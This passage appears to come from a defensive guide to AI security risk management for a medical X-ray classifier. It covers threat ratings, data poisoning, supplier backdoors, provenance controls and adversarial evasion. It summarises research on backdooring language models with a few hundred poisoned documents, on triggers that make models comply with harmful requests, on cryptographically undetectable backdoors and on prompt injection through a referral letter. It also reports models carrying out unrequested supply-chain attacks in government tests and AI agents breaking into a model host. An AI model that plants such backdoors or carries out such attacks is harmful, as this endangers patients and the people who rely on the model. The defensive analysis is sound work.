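The company then considers each asset with each attacker in mind. With 12 assets and four attackers there are 48 pairs, and most need only one line. For example, the sender of a letter cannot reach the training labels, so that pair needs no further work. A pair needs more work if the attacker can reach the asset and the asset has a weakness that serves the attacker's aim.

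#### Two checklists

Public catalogues of attacks can help a company find gaps in its threat model. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It treats predictive models such as the classifier separately from generative ones such as the assistant. The company can check its threat model against each type of attack listed.

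MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base from the US non-profit MITRE, sorts attackers' methods by the stages of an attack, from gathering information and gaining access to causing damage. It also includes case studies of real incidents and researchers' exercises. It is more useful for tracing a single attack from start to finish. With the planted referral letter, the attacker has to learn that the hospital uses an assistant, get the letter into the patient file, have the assistant read it and hope that the radiologist doesn't notice the missing nodule. The hospital can do little about the first step, since it may have announced the assistant in a press release, but it can intervene at each of the others.

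Neither catalogue shows how common each attack is. Researchers publish methods that are new or technically interesting, so crude attacks may be under-represented. AESIA warns readers not to treat its list as complete, although it includes side-channel attacks, which many companies would miss. In these attacks, someone learns about a model from its response times or power consumption. The X-ray company should consider them if the classifier runs on a hospital's own hardware. For each entry that seems irrelevant, the company should record in a line why it does not apply, so that an assessor can tell it was not overlooked.

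### How AI models change assumptions about attackers

AI models have weakened the argument, common among companies, that an attack is unlikely because it takes rare skill. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well advanced models carry out cyberattacks without human help. Its post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that the models' results on the institute's cyber tasks were above the trend since 2024.

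In September 2026 the institute reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested with the cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

These tests cover break-ins to computer systems, so they do not show that a model can produce an adversarial X-ray. An attacker who uses the public version of such a model also has to get past its safeguards. The results still matter to the X-ray company because a break-in is often the first step towards planting a backdoor or stealing the model file.

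The company should therefore revise any low rating that depends on the attacker's lack of skill. Ratings that depend on a lack of access or motive are more reliable, because an AI model does not give anyone a reason to harm a radiology patient and cannot readily supply a legitimate-looking account at the hospital. The company should also assume in its tests that the attacker has a copy of the classifier, even if it has kept the file secret so far.

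### Why likelihood numbers are weak

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company can use repair records to estimate the probability of harm from a faulty scanner. It usually has no such records for deliberate attacks, and the absence of known attacks is only weak evidence that an attack is unlikely.

Suppose the classifier has run in 12 hospitals for two years, or 24 hospital-years, without a known attack. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the rate, at 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of observations. Here that is 3/24, or 12.5% per hospital per year. The record is therefore compatible with an average of anywhere from zero to 1.5 attacks a year across the 12 hospitals.

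Even this wide range is optimistic. It assumes that somebody would have noticed an attack, but a single misread scan looks much like an ordinary error. It treats the hospitals as independent, but they all run the same model, so a method that works in one will probably work in the others. It also assumes that next year will resemble the last two, but one published tool could make the attack easy overnight. Unlike equipment faults, attackers adapt to defences, and one who can no longer alter scans may tamper with the referral letters instead.

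Assessors tend to rate how easily someone could carry out an attack. They look at the access, knowledge, time and equipment it takes, and at whether an attacker can repeat it. The FDA's guidance on device cybersecurity likewise asks manufacturers to assess exploitability, because they cannot estimate the probability of an attack from past data.

Many easy attacks never happen because nobody gains from them, so the rating should include the attacker's likely gain as well as the ease of the attack. A loan applicant profits directly from a wrong score, for example, while few people would profit from a misread X-ray. The rating is still a guess at probability, but its reasons are written down, so another assessor can challenge it more easily than a bare "2% per year". The company can test each rating by moving it up one level. If that changes the threat's priority, the company should investigate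 the threat further before settling on a rating.

For a medical device, the severity rating should be based on harm to the patient. The CEN and CENELEC draft uses the AI Act's definition of risk but defines "cybersecurity risk" separately, as potential loss or disruption from an incident. One altered scan hardly disrupts the classifier, but it could lead to a patient's death.

### Five threats to the X-ray system

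The ratings below, like the rest of the example, are invented. Likelihood is low if the attacker needs privileged access or must succeed at several separate steps, medium if an ordinary account is enough, and high if almost anyone could supply the input. Harm is severe if a patient could die, serious if a doctor would probably catch the error but might not, and moderate if nobody would be physically hurt.

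| Threat | Likelihood | Harm | Priority | Required outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels in one hospital's training data | Low | Severe | High | With any one hospital's labels corrupted, the classifier still finds at least 430 of 500 urgent scans (normally 450) |
| Backdoor in the supplied image model | Low | Severe | Medium | The company can prove which version it installed and return to a clean one within a day |
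| Altered scan from a valid account | Medium | Severe | High | Of 100 urgent scans that the classifier would normally flag, at most 10 miss the front of the queue after an attack; a radiologist reads every scan within four hours |
| Hidden instruction in a referral letter | High | Serious | High | At most 1 in 100 planted instructions removes a finding from the draft; a radiologist checks every draft against the scan |
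| Finding out who was in the training data | Medium | Moderate | Low | A test attacker guesses correctly at most 55% of the time, where chance gives 50% |

The company set priorities with a rule rather than by multiplying likelihood and severity scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, multiplying would give a rare but fatal attack (1 × 5) the same score as a constant nuisance (5 × 1). Under the rule, severe harm always means at least medium priority. The priority rises to high if the likelihood is medium or above, or if one act endangers patients in every hospital. False labels in the training data meet the last condition because all 12 hospitals use the resulting model, but the backdoor does not, because the attacker still has to put the trigger on each scan.

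Raising each likelihood by one level raises the backdoor's priority from medium to high. Its low likelihood rating rests partly on the assumption that breaking into a supplier is difficult, and the UK tests call that kind of assumption into question. The company would do well to treat the backdoor as high priority until it has examined the supplier's security.

#### Writing the required outcome

A company could adopt a measure such as adversarial training and still miss half of the altered scans. A testable outcome specifies the attack, what the attacker knows, the quantity to measure and the limit. For the altered scan, it might read: "An attacker who has a copy of the classifier and can make only changes that a radiologist would not notice has an attack success rate of at most 10%." The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, which here is to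 keep an urgent scan from the front of the queue.

The limit should depend on how much harm the company and its hospitals will tolerate. Suppose an employee could alter 20 urgent scans before anyone became suspicious. A 10% limit would allow two of them to be sorted as non-urgent. Even two patients with a collapsed lung are too many if their scans can wait until the next day, so the outcome also includes a four-hour limit on reading time. That second limit applies however the attacker fooled the classifier, so it would protect patients even from attacks nobody has thought of.

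A limit may be too easy if the system already meets it, and is useless if no system could. In the earlier example of a classifier with a separate image-quality check, an attacker got between 10 and 40 of 100 altered scans past both. That system would meet the 10% limit only in the best case, so the company would have to improve it or justify a higher limit.

#### Recording what is accepted

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place, and a named person has to accept it. That person should have authority over patient safety and should not be the engineer who built the defence. For each threat, the company should record the rating and its reasons, the required outcome, the residual risk, the person who accepted it, the date and the events that would reopen the decision. AESIA suggests recording, for each combination of person, asset and vulnerability,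 who is responsible, who is accountable and whom the company has to consult or inform.

The low-priority threat in the table shows why the reopening events matter. The company accepts that an attacker may do slightly better than chance at finding out whose images were in the training data, because the images come from general hospital patients and membership reveals little about them. If the company later adds images from a study of a rare disease, that acceptance would no longer be valid, even if the model's resistance to the attack hasn't changed.

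The AI Act lets device makers include AI-specific risks in the risk management they already carry out under product law, so they do not need a second set of files. The European Union has told the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to include these risks.

Some of the required outcomes depend on the hospital. The company can't make a radiologist read every scan within four hours, so it has to state this condition in the instructions for use, along with the remaining threats. A small hospital with no radiologist at night may be unable to meet it. The company would then have to reassess the altered-scan threat for that hospital, without assuming the four-hour limit, before installing the system there.

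## Protecting training data and supplied models

Two of the threats to the X-ray system, false labels in one hospital's data and a backdoor in the supplied image model, enter before the classifier processes its first real scan. The company has to deal with them during development because tests on the finished model are poor at finding them.

### How a few poisoned examples can change a model

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps so that its answers on the training examples move closer to the labels. An attacker who wants to lower a model's overall accuracy has to outweigh the correct examples, which move the parameters the other way. Correct examples do much less to counteract a backdoor, which changes the model's answer only when an input contains a particular trigger. Suppose 250 urgent scans among the 200,000 training images carry a small mark in one corner and the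 label "not urgent". No other image has the mark, so the remaining 199,750 contain no evidence against the link between mark and label, and adding more clean images wouldn't provide any.

Such a classifier still passes an ordinary accuracy test, because the test images lack the mark. The company could add marks to them, but it would have to guess which one the attacker chose.

### Experiments with poisoned text

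The best evidence on how little poisoned data it takes to corrupt a model comes from language models. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text used for training. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but matched uncorrupted models on standard medical benchmarks.

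Alber and colleagues poisoned training data about some medical concepts and left others alone as controls. They also counted how often each concept occurs in The Pile. Depression, strokes and blood pressure are common, while the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. Rare terms may be easier to poison because there is less correct text to counter the false text, though the counts alone don't prove this.

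This attack was simulated, so nobody altered the public copy of The Pile, and a model that repeats more errors does not necessarily harm patients. The 0.001% figure is also a share of the training text, so on its own it doesn't show whether more training data would make a model safer. If an attacker always needed the same share, a dataset ten times as large would require ten times as many poisoned documents.

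Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Some of the smaller models got half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers trained each combination three times with different random starting points.

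The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one, so the attack still worked when the poisoned share was about 20 times smaller.

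Further experiments supported the same conclusion. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface gave similar results. The fine-tuned Llama models behaved normally when a phrase only resembled the trigger, so a tester who guessed almost the right phrase would see nothing wrong.

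Producing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more poisoned data. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that normally follows. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Their largest model is also small by current standards. The X-ray company therefore cannot use 250 as a threshold in its threat model, especially for an image classifier.

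The finding does show a problem with limits set only as percentages. If the X-ray company caps each hospital's contribution at 8% of the training images, one hospital can still supply 16,000. The cap limits the damage from a wholly corrupted export but still allows a few hundred marked images.

More recent work in health care looks at fine-tuning, the stage a medical company is most likely to carry out itself. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) used real patient data to test attacks on disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment tasks. Poisoned samples could manipulate both open and proprietary models without markedly lowering their general performance. If the X-ray company fine-tuned its report assistant on a few thousand old reports, anyone who could add to that collection could try the same attack. These experiments all took place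 in research settings, so they show that such attacks are possible but provide little evidence of how often anyone attempts them.

### Controls on the training data

The controls below are listed in the order they apply to an image, from the hospital to the finished model. They also apply to fine-tuning, since CEN and CENELEC define fine-tuning data as a subset of training data. Documents that the assistant retrieves in daily use need different protection because they are never used in training.

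#### Approved sources

The X-ray company accepts images only from the 12 hospitals it has contracts with, and text only from collections it has reviewed. This keeps out strangers, who could otherwise publish a poisoned set of chest X-rays and wait for someone to use it. It does not protect against a dishonest employee at an approved hospital.

Strangers can sometimes tamper with a respected source too. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. That is more than 1,000 times the share that was enough to poison their largest model. A developer of a medical model can reduce this exposure by leaving out the open web, which would remove some relevant text but keep most of it. Alber and colleagues found that most of the medical concepts in The Pile come from the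 research papers and abstracts in PubMed. Papers can also be wrong or fraudulent, but fewer people can publish a paper than can post text on the open web.

The company should keep its own copy of whatever it approves. If it stores only a list of web addresses, the owner of a page can change the content after the review.

#### Provenance records

For each image, the company records the hospital, the scanner, the export date, the person who assigned the label, any later change, and every dataset version and model that used the image. These records don't prevent an attack, but they save a great deal of work afterwards. Suppose a hospital reports that someone misused a labelling account in March. The company can use the records to identify the 1,400 images that the account touched, so it doesn't have to suspect all 200,000.

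An insider can enter false details, and a truthful record of who labelled an image is no evidence that the label is right. The company should at least make sure the people who label images can add to the record but not rewrite it.

#### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single pixel in an image produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same value. The company hashes each image on arrival and again just before training. If the two values differ, the file has changed in between.

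The company makes some of those changes itself. Converting an image to another format changes its hash, so the company needs to record the hash before and after the conversion, along with the version of the software used. Hashes can't reveal tampering if an intruder can replace both the image and the list of hashes.

A digital signature lets the company detect a replaced list. The hospital signs its list of hashes with a private key, and the company checks the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who doesn't have the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered list.

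A signature proves where a file came from but not that it is harmless. If an employee relabels images of collapsed lungs before the export, the hospital unknowingly signs the poisoned export, and every later signature check succeeds. Someone who steals the hospital's private key can also sign any file in its name.

#### Separate permissions for labelling and release

A radiologist who labels images should not be able to approve a dataset for training, and the engineer who trains the model should not hold the key that signs the release. With these duties separated, one dishonest person or one stolen password is not enough to get poisoned data into the product. Two people who collude can still do it, and so can an administrator who can grant themselves both permissions. Small companies find this separation hard to maintain because the same three or four people tend to do everything.

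Somebody other than the labeller can also check the labels. Suppose someone falsified 250 of the roughly 16,700 labels in one hospital's export, or 1.5%. If a second radiologist re-reads 200 randomly chosen images, the chance of finding at least one false label is 1 − (1 − 0.015)^200, or about 95%. With 50 false labels, the chance drops to about 45%. A single wrong label may not look suspicious, since radiologists disagree about some scans anyway. Re-reading also misses clean-label poisoning, because the labels in such an attack are correct.

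#### Outlier and duplicate checks

Software can search the images for groups that look unlike the rest, or that push the model's internal values in the same unusual direction. It can also look for near-copies, which an attacker might insert to strengthen an effect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) suggests that such statistical methods will probably expose backdoors planted through data alone. The defender also has the advantage of moving second because, as Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model.

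Searching the training data for the unwanted behaviour itself is less reliable. Souly and colleagues cite research in which a language model learned an attacker's response that never appeared in the training text, so filtering for that response would have found nothing.

False alarms are a bigger problem in medicine than in most fields. Scans of patients with unusual anatomy are outliers, and so are scans from very old machines. If the company deletes such images automatically, the classifier gets worse for those patients, so a radiologist should review flagged images before any are deleted.

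#### Protected test data

If the company draws its test images at random from the hospital exports, false labels end up in both the training set and the test set. A classifier that has learned to call some collapsed lungs "not urgent" is then scored as correct when it does so. The company should collect test images separately, ask radiologists from outside the 12 hospitals to label them, and store them where the training team cannot read or change them. The test will then expose false labels that have made the classifier worse on ordinary scans. It will still miss a backdoor, because the test images won't contain the trigger.

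#### Clean rebuilds

In a clean rebuild, the company retrains the model from the verified original images on a freshly installed machine, using the recorded code and settings. If the result differs from the released model, someone may have tampered with the training server or the model file.

Two untampered training runs also differ slightly, because training uses random numbers and often processes the data in a different order. The comparison works much better if the company makes training repeatable. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by sorting the training examples into a fixed order and fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random numbers.

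Rebuilding the model reproduces any poison still in the data or in a supplied component, so it is most useful when the company already knows from its provenance records which images to leave out. Continuing to train the suspect model on clean data takes less computation, but Souly and colleagues observed that the backdoor declined slowly, so the company can't be certain when it has gone.

### Limiting the effect of poison that gets through

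All of these controls can miss something. Levine and Feizi developed a method that still gives a mathematical guarantee when a few poisoned images have reached the training set. For the X-ray classifier, it would work as follows:

1. A fixed rule computes a number from the content of each training image and uses that number to assign the image to one of 50 parts. With 200,000 images, each part receives about 4,000.
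2. The company trains a separate model on each part.
3. All 50 models read each new scan, and the majority decides whether it is urgent.

The rule must depend only on the image and its label. If the company assigned images to parts in order of arrival, one extra image at the start would shift all the others and could change every part. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

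#### The guarantee

Suppose 38 models vote "urgent" and 12 vote "not urgent". Inserting or removing one training image changes one part, so it changes one model and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning side to the losing side and the lead of 26 shrinks by two. After 12 such changes the vote is at worst 26 to 24, so the scan still counts as urgent. A thirteenth change could produce a tie at 25.

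More generally, if the winner has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the result survives *r* changes as long as *a* − *r* > *b* + *r*, or *r* < (*a* − *b*)/2. For 38 and 12, *r* must be below 13. (If the company decides in advance that ties count as urgent, an urgent verdict survives one more change.)

The argument holds whatever the poisoned images look like, so an attacker cannot defeat it by designing them more cleverly. It also applies when the company does not know whether its data are clean. If the company sees a vote of 38 to 12, it can conclude that the original data would have led to the same verdict, provided an attacker made at most 12 changes.

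Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered image may land in a different part, so the same vote survives only six altered images. Levine and Feizi offer a variant for attackers who change only labels. It ignores the label when it assigns an image to a part, so one false label affects only one vote and the result survives 12 false labels. The 50 models in this variant can also share features learned without labels from all 200,000 images, which makes them considerably more accurate.

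*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool the models without any poisoning. The guarantee then depends on the models' vote on the scan with the mark already on it. If the mark alone could mislead a clean model, the attacker is using evasion and doesn't need to poison anything.

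#### The cost

Each model learns from 2% of the images. If 5% of them are urgent, as in the monthly scans, each model sees only 200 urgent examples, and some rare conditions may be missing from its part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured how splitting the data this way affects accuracy on three public image collections. The last column of the table below shows how many training images could be inserted or removed with the vote staying correct for at least half of the test images.

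| Images | Parts | Training images per part | Accuracy | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 50 | About 780 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |

Digits are easy to recognise from a few examples, so the method loses little there. On the photographs, a single model in the group of 50 was right only 56.39% of the time, and voting raised this to 70.16%. Using 250 parts made both the accuracy and the guarantee worse, because models that had seen so few images seldom agreed. Chest X-rays are probably more like the photographs than the digits. The company would have to measure whether the 50 models together still find 450 of 500 urgent scans, and run 500,000 model readings a month instead of 10,000.

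Even when all 50 models agree, the guarantee covers only about 25 changes to the training data. An attacker with 250 poisoned images would exceed that limit, though the attack might still fail. Covering 250 changes would take more than 500 models, each trained on fewer than 400 images.

A better voting scheme is unlikely to help much. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting among models is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if the conjecture is true and each model learns from as few examples as possible. The largest improvements would then have to come from models that need less data.

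To defend against one corrupted hospital, the company could adapt the idea by training one model per hospital. A hospital could then change at most one of the 12 votes, however many labels it falsified, and a vote of 9 to 3 would survive two corrupted hospitals. This holds only if someone at one hospital cannot submit images in another's name, which signatures on the exports can prevent. Each model would learn from about 16,700 images, all from one hospital's scanners and patients, so it might do badly at other hospitals. Since false labels from one hospital are a high priority in the threat model, the company has good reason to try this version before the one with 50 parts.

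### Bought and downloaded models

Splitting the data does not protect against a poisoned component. If all 50 models start from the same supplied image model, they may all contain the same backdoor. Such reuse is common in medicine. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) reports that clinical researchers build on shared language models such as BioBERT because training one from scratch takes a lot of computing power.

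#### Files that run code

Just opening a model file can be dangerous. Python's pickle format, which many older model files use, can contain instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the parameters and a description of them. The company should accept only these newer formats, or convert older files on an isolated machine. A safe format does not protect against a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of ordinary parameters.

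Datasets can run code as well. In July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the industry, using a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its processing machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and described the company's published software packages as verified clean. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't mean the intruders lacked the access to publish one. A customer who had recorded a model's hash before July could check for tampering by downloading the model again and comparing the hashes.

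#### Signatures and inventories

A supplier can sign a model the same way a hospital signs its export. The signature should cover the configuration files as well as the parameters, since a changed setting can alter the model's behaviour. The X-ray company checks the signature after the download and again whenever it builds or installs the product. This stops an attacker who replaces the file on the supplier's download server, but not one who got into the supplier's training process, because the supplier will then sign the backdoored model. The company should also identify the model by its hash rather than by a name such as "latest version", which may refer to a different file next month.

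An inventory lists everything that went into the product. US law requires makers of connected devices to list their software components, and the X-ray company should add the supplied model, its version and hash, the datasets and the conversion tools. If the supplier announces a break-in, the company can look up which hospitals run the affected version. However, the company can list only what it knows about, and the supplied image model may derive from an older model that the supplier never mentioned.

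#### Evidence from the supplier

The company can ask the supplier for what it cannot see in the file:

- Where did the training data come from, and who could change them?
- Does the model build on an earlier one, and whose was it?
- Who had access to the training machines and the signing key?
- Which backdoor tests did the supplier run, and which triggers did it try?
- How quickly will the supplier report a break-in or a change to the model?

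The contract should include the last answer. The others are more credible if the supplier backs them with training logs or an outside audit. Some suppliers will refuse, especially large ones that have many customers and little to gain from one medical company. The company should then record the model's origin as unknown and raise the likelihood rating of the backdoor threat, even if the model performs very well.

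A clean result in the supplier's backdoor tests is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, because the tests can only rule out triggers that somebody tried or that a search method is good at finding.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a buyer with full access to a model cannot always tell by examining it whether it contains a hidden mechanism. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm returns a model that passes the bank's accuracy tests but contains such a mechanism. Anyone with the secret key can slightly change an application, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, and the classifier will approve it. The firm could sell this as a service to applicants.

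The first construction works for any model. The firm adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the fine details of the input, and the model changes its answer only if the signature is valid. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original is computationally infeasible, so the bank could submit test applications for years without detecting the change. Even someone who has seen several manipulated applications could not produce a new one. But the change is hidden only from testers who submit inputs and look at the answers. An expert who examines the model's internal structure might still discover the signature check.

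The second construction hides the backdoor even from that expert. The bank receives the full model and all the training data but has no efficient way to detect it. The firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for random Fourier feature models and networks with a single hidden layer, two fairly simple types of model that rely on randomly chosen features. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers and computer scientists believe.

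They conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. For inspection of the full model, this conclusion goes further than their proofs, which do not cover deep networks such as the X-ray company's image model. They are still right to advise anyone who uses a model from an untrusted party to assume that it may contain a backdoor, because the failure of inspection in two simple cases is no reason to expect it to succeed in a far more complicated one.

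The result also affects what a supplier can promise about evasion. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, the buyer might receive a classifier that looks identical to a robust one but has an adversarial example for every input.

#### What a buyer can still do

Fine-tuning the supplied model does not reliably remove the signature-based backdoor, which can survive further training. A more thorough remedy is for the supplier to prove mathematically that it ran the training algorithm correctly, with random numbers that the buyer provided or that several parties generated together. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. It also helps only if the buyer specifies the algorithm and the supplier merely provides the computers,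 whereas most companies buy a model because they want the supplier's expertise.

If the company does a clean rebuild by repeating a supplier's training, it should choose its own random seed. Reusing the supplier's seed will reproduce any backdoor that the supplier hid in the random numbers.

An attacker who can only poison data has less power than a dishonest supplier. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn the rule for recognising a trigger from those examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker's training will not install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

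Kaneko's experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters matched the prediction. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The proof offers limited reassurance. The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which usually become available only after an incident or a lucky test. Kaneko addresses how to work out the trigger rule, not how to detect a backdoor. The proof also excludes attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs themselves to the secret rule, so it doesn't cover every form of clean-label poisoning.

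Together, the two proofs suggest that the X-ray company should be strictest with whoever runs the training. A supplier who controls the training may leave no traces of tampering, while a hospital employee who falsifies labels leaves traces in data that the company holds and can examine.

The company required that it be able to prove which version of the supplied image model it had installed and return to a clean one within a day. Hashes and the inventory can prove the version, but nobody can show that the replacement is clean. The company should therefore keep a replacement ready that it trained itself or bought from a different supplier, because whoever planted a backdoor in the first model is unlikely to have planted one in the replacement too.

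## Making the model resist manipulated inputs

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the scan that the classifier reads, so clean training data and a trustworthy supplier don't protect against it. The X-ray company can harden the classifier so that small changes to a scan no longer alter its answer. It can also make scans harder to tamper with on their way from the scanner to the classifier.

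### Why a chosen change works when random noise doesn't

A simple classifier might multiply the brightness of each pixel in a greyscale scan by a fixed weight, add up the results and flag the scan as urgent if the total exceeds a threshold. In this example, the scan is 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01.

To hide an urgent scan, an attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by one grey level and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by one. Each change lowers the total by only 0.00004, but together the 50,176 changes lower it by about 2.

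Random noise might also move every pixel by one grey level, up or down with equal chance. About half of these changes raise the total and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical net effect is 224 (√50,176) times the effect of one pixel, or about 0.009. A scan 1 above the threshold therefore stays urgent under the noise but not under the attack.

Many components of deep networks are linear over short distances, and researchers generally attribute adversarial examples to these components, according to Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. An attacker needs to know which direction of change to a given scan lowers the model's score fastest. Someone with a copy of the model can compute this direction from the model's gradient, and someone without one can estimate it from the model's answers or from a similar model.

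*Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* mentions other explanations for this vulnerability. Some research attributes it to sparse training data, which leave a model's behaviour unstable across much of the huge space of possible inputs. The paper also mentions a link with models whose error changes steeply around some inputs.

### An attack on chest X-rays

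Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues attacked three medical classifiers they had built. One recognised collapsed lungs on public chest X-rays. Like the invented company's classifier, it was a standard network first trained on photographs by other people, then fine-tuned for the medical task.

The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.02 and refined the change in 20 steps. If brightness was scaled from 0 to 1, that limit is about five of the 255 grey levels. The researchers also tried a visible patch that works on any image. As a control, they used a patch made from a real X-ray that the classifier had rated with high confidence.

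| Input | Accuracy on chest X-rays |
|---|---|
| Unaltered scans | 94.9% |
| Small changes to the pixels, attacker has the model | 0% |
| Small changes to the pixels, attacker has only a similar model | 15.1% |
| Patch made from a real X-ray | 92.1% |
| Adversarial patch, attacker has the model | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, attacker has only a similar model | 9.7% |

The real patch reduced accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, so the adversarial patch's pattern caused the damage, not the area it covered. Attacks on the other two classifiers, for retinal photographs and skin lesions, also reduced accuracy to 0% when the attacker had the model.

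The experiment favoured the attacker in some ways. The classifiers had no defences, and the "similar model" shared the target's architecture. The researchers looked at the images themselves and judged the small changes invisible, but did not formally test whether radiologists could see them.

Medical images may be easier targets than everyday photographs. Hospitals take them in standard positions and exposures, so an attack doesn't have to keep working when the lighting or angle changes. Many medical products also start from the same few networks, which makes it easier to prepare an attack on one model and use it on another.

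Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025), in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*, still describe radiology systems as vulnerable to changes that radiologists may not notice. In 2026, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* reviewed work on X-rays and CT scans in which attacks drastically reduced the accuracy of advanced models.

### Who would gain, and who has access

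In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argue that health care is a plausible place for these attacks to appear because so many people there would profit from a different answer. Their two articles describe several possible attackers:

- A clinic might alter photographs of moles if an insurer pays for removal only when a classifier has confirmed melanoma.
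- An insurer might alter mildly abnormal eye images to reduce the number of operations it has to cover.
- A drug company might add noise to images taken after treatment, so that an algorithm measures a better result.
- A doctor might add certain phrases to a record because an algorithm would otherwise refuse a painkiller to a patient who badly needs it.

Cruder manipulation is already common. Finlayson and colleagues put medical fraud at $250 billion and point out that some clinics routinely bill for more expensive services than they provide. But as of 2019 they knew of no sophisticated adversarial attack in health care.

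Few people today would profit from a misread scan in the X-ray company's queue. But if insurers began to pay for follow-up scans only after the classifier flagged an X-ray, clinics would profit from false alarms, and the company would have to revise its threat model.

A common reply is that most attackers lack the necessary access. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* describes white-box attacks as impractical because outsiders can rarely get the details of a model. Black-box attacks are more practical but succeed less often. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) advise most companies against building robust models because many attacks are unlikely or are better handled outside machine learning.

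*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. The practical attacks are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites the same group's view that real attackers "don't compute gradients".

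This evidence applies only partly to medical images. The features of network traffic depend on one another, which limits what an attacker can change, whereas anyone who can edit an image can change each pixel separately. The access argument is convincing for strangers but weak for a clinic that submits its own images and profits from the result. The X-ray company can reasonably treat sophisticated attacks as rare, but it should still test against an attacker who has a copy of the classifier.

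### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the best-known way to harden a model. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average *worst* loss small:

minimise over θ: the average, over all training images *x* with labels *y*, of max *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)

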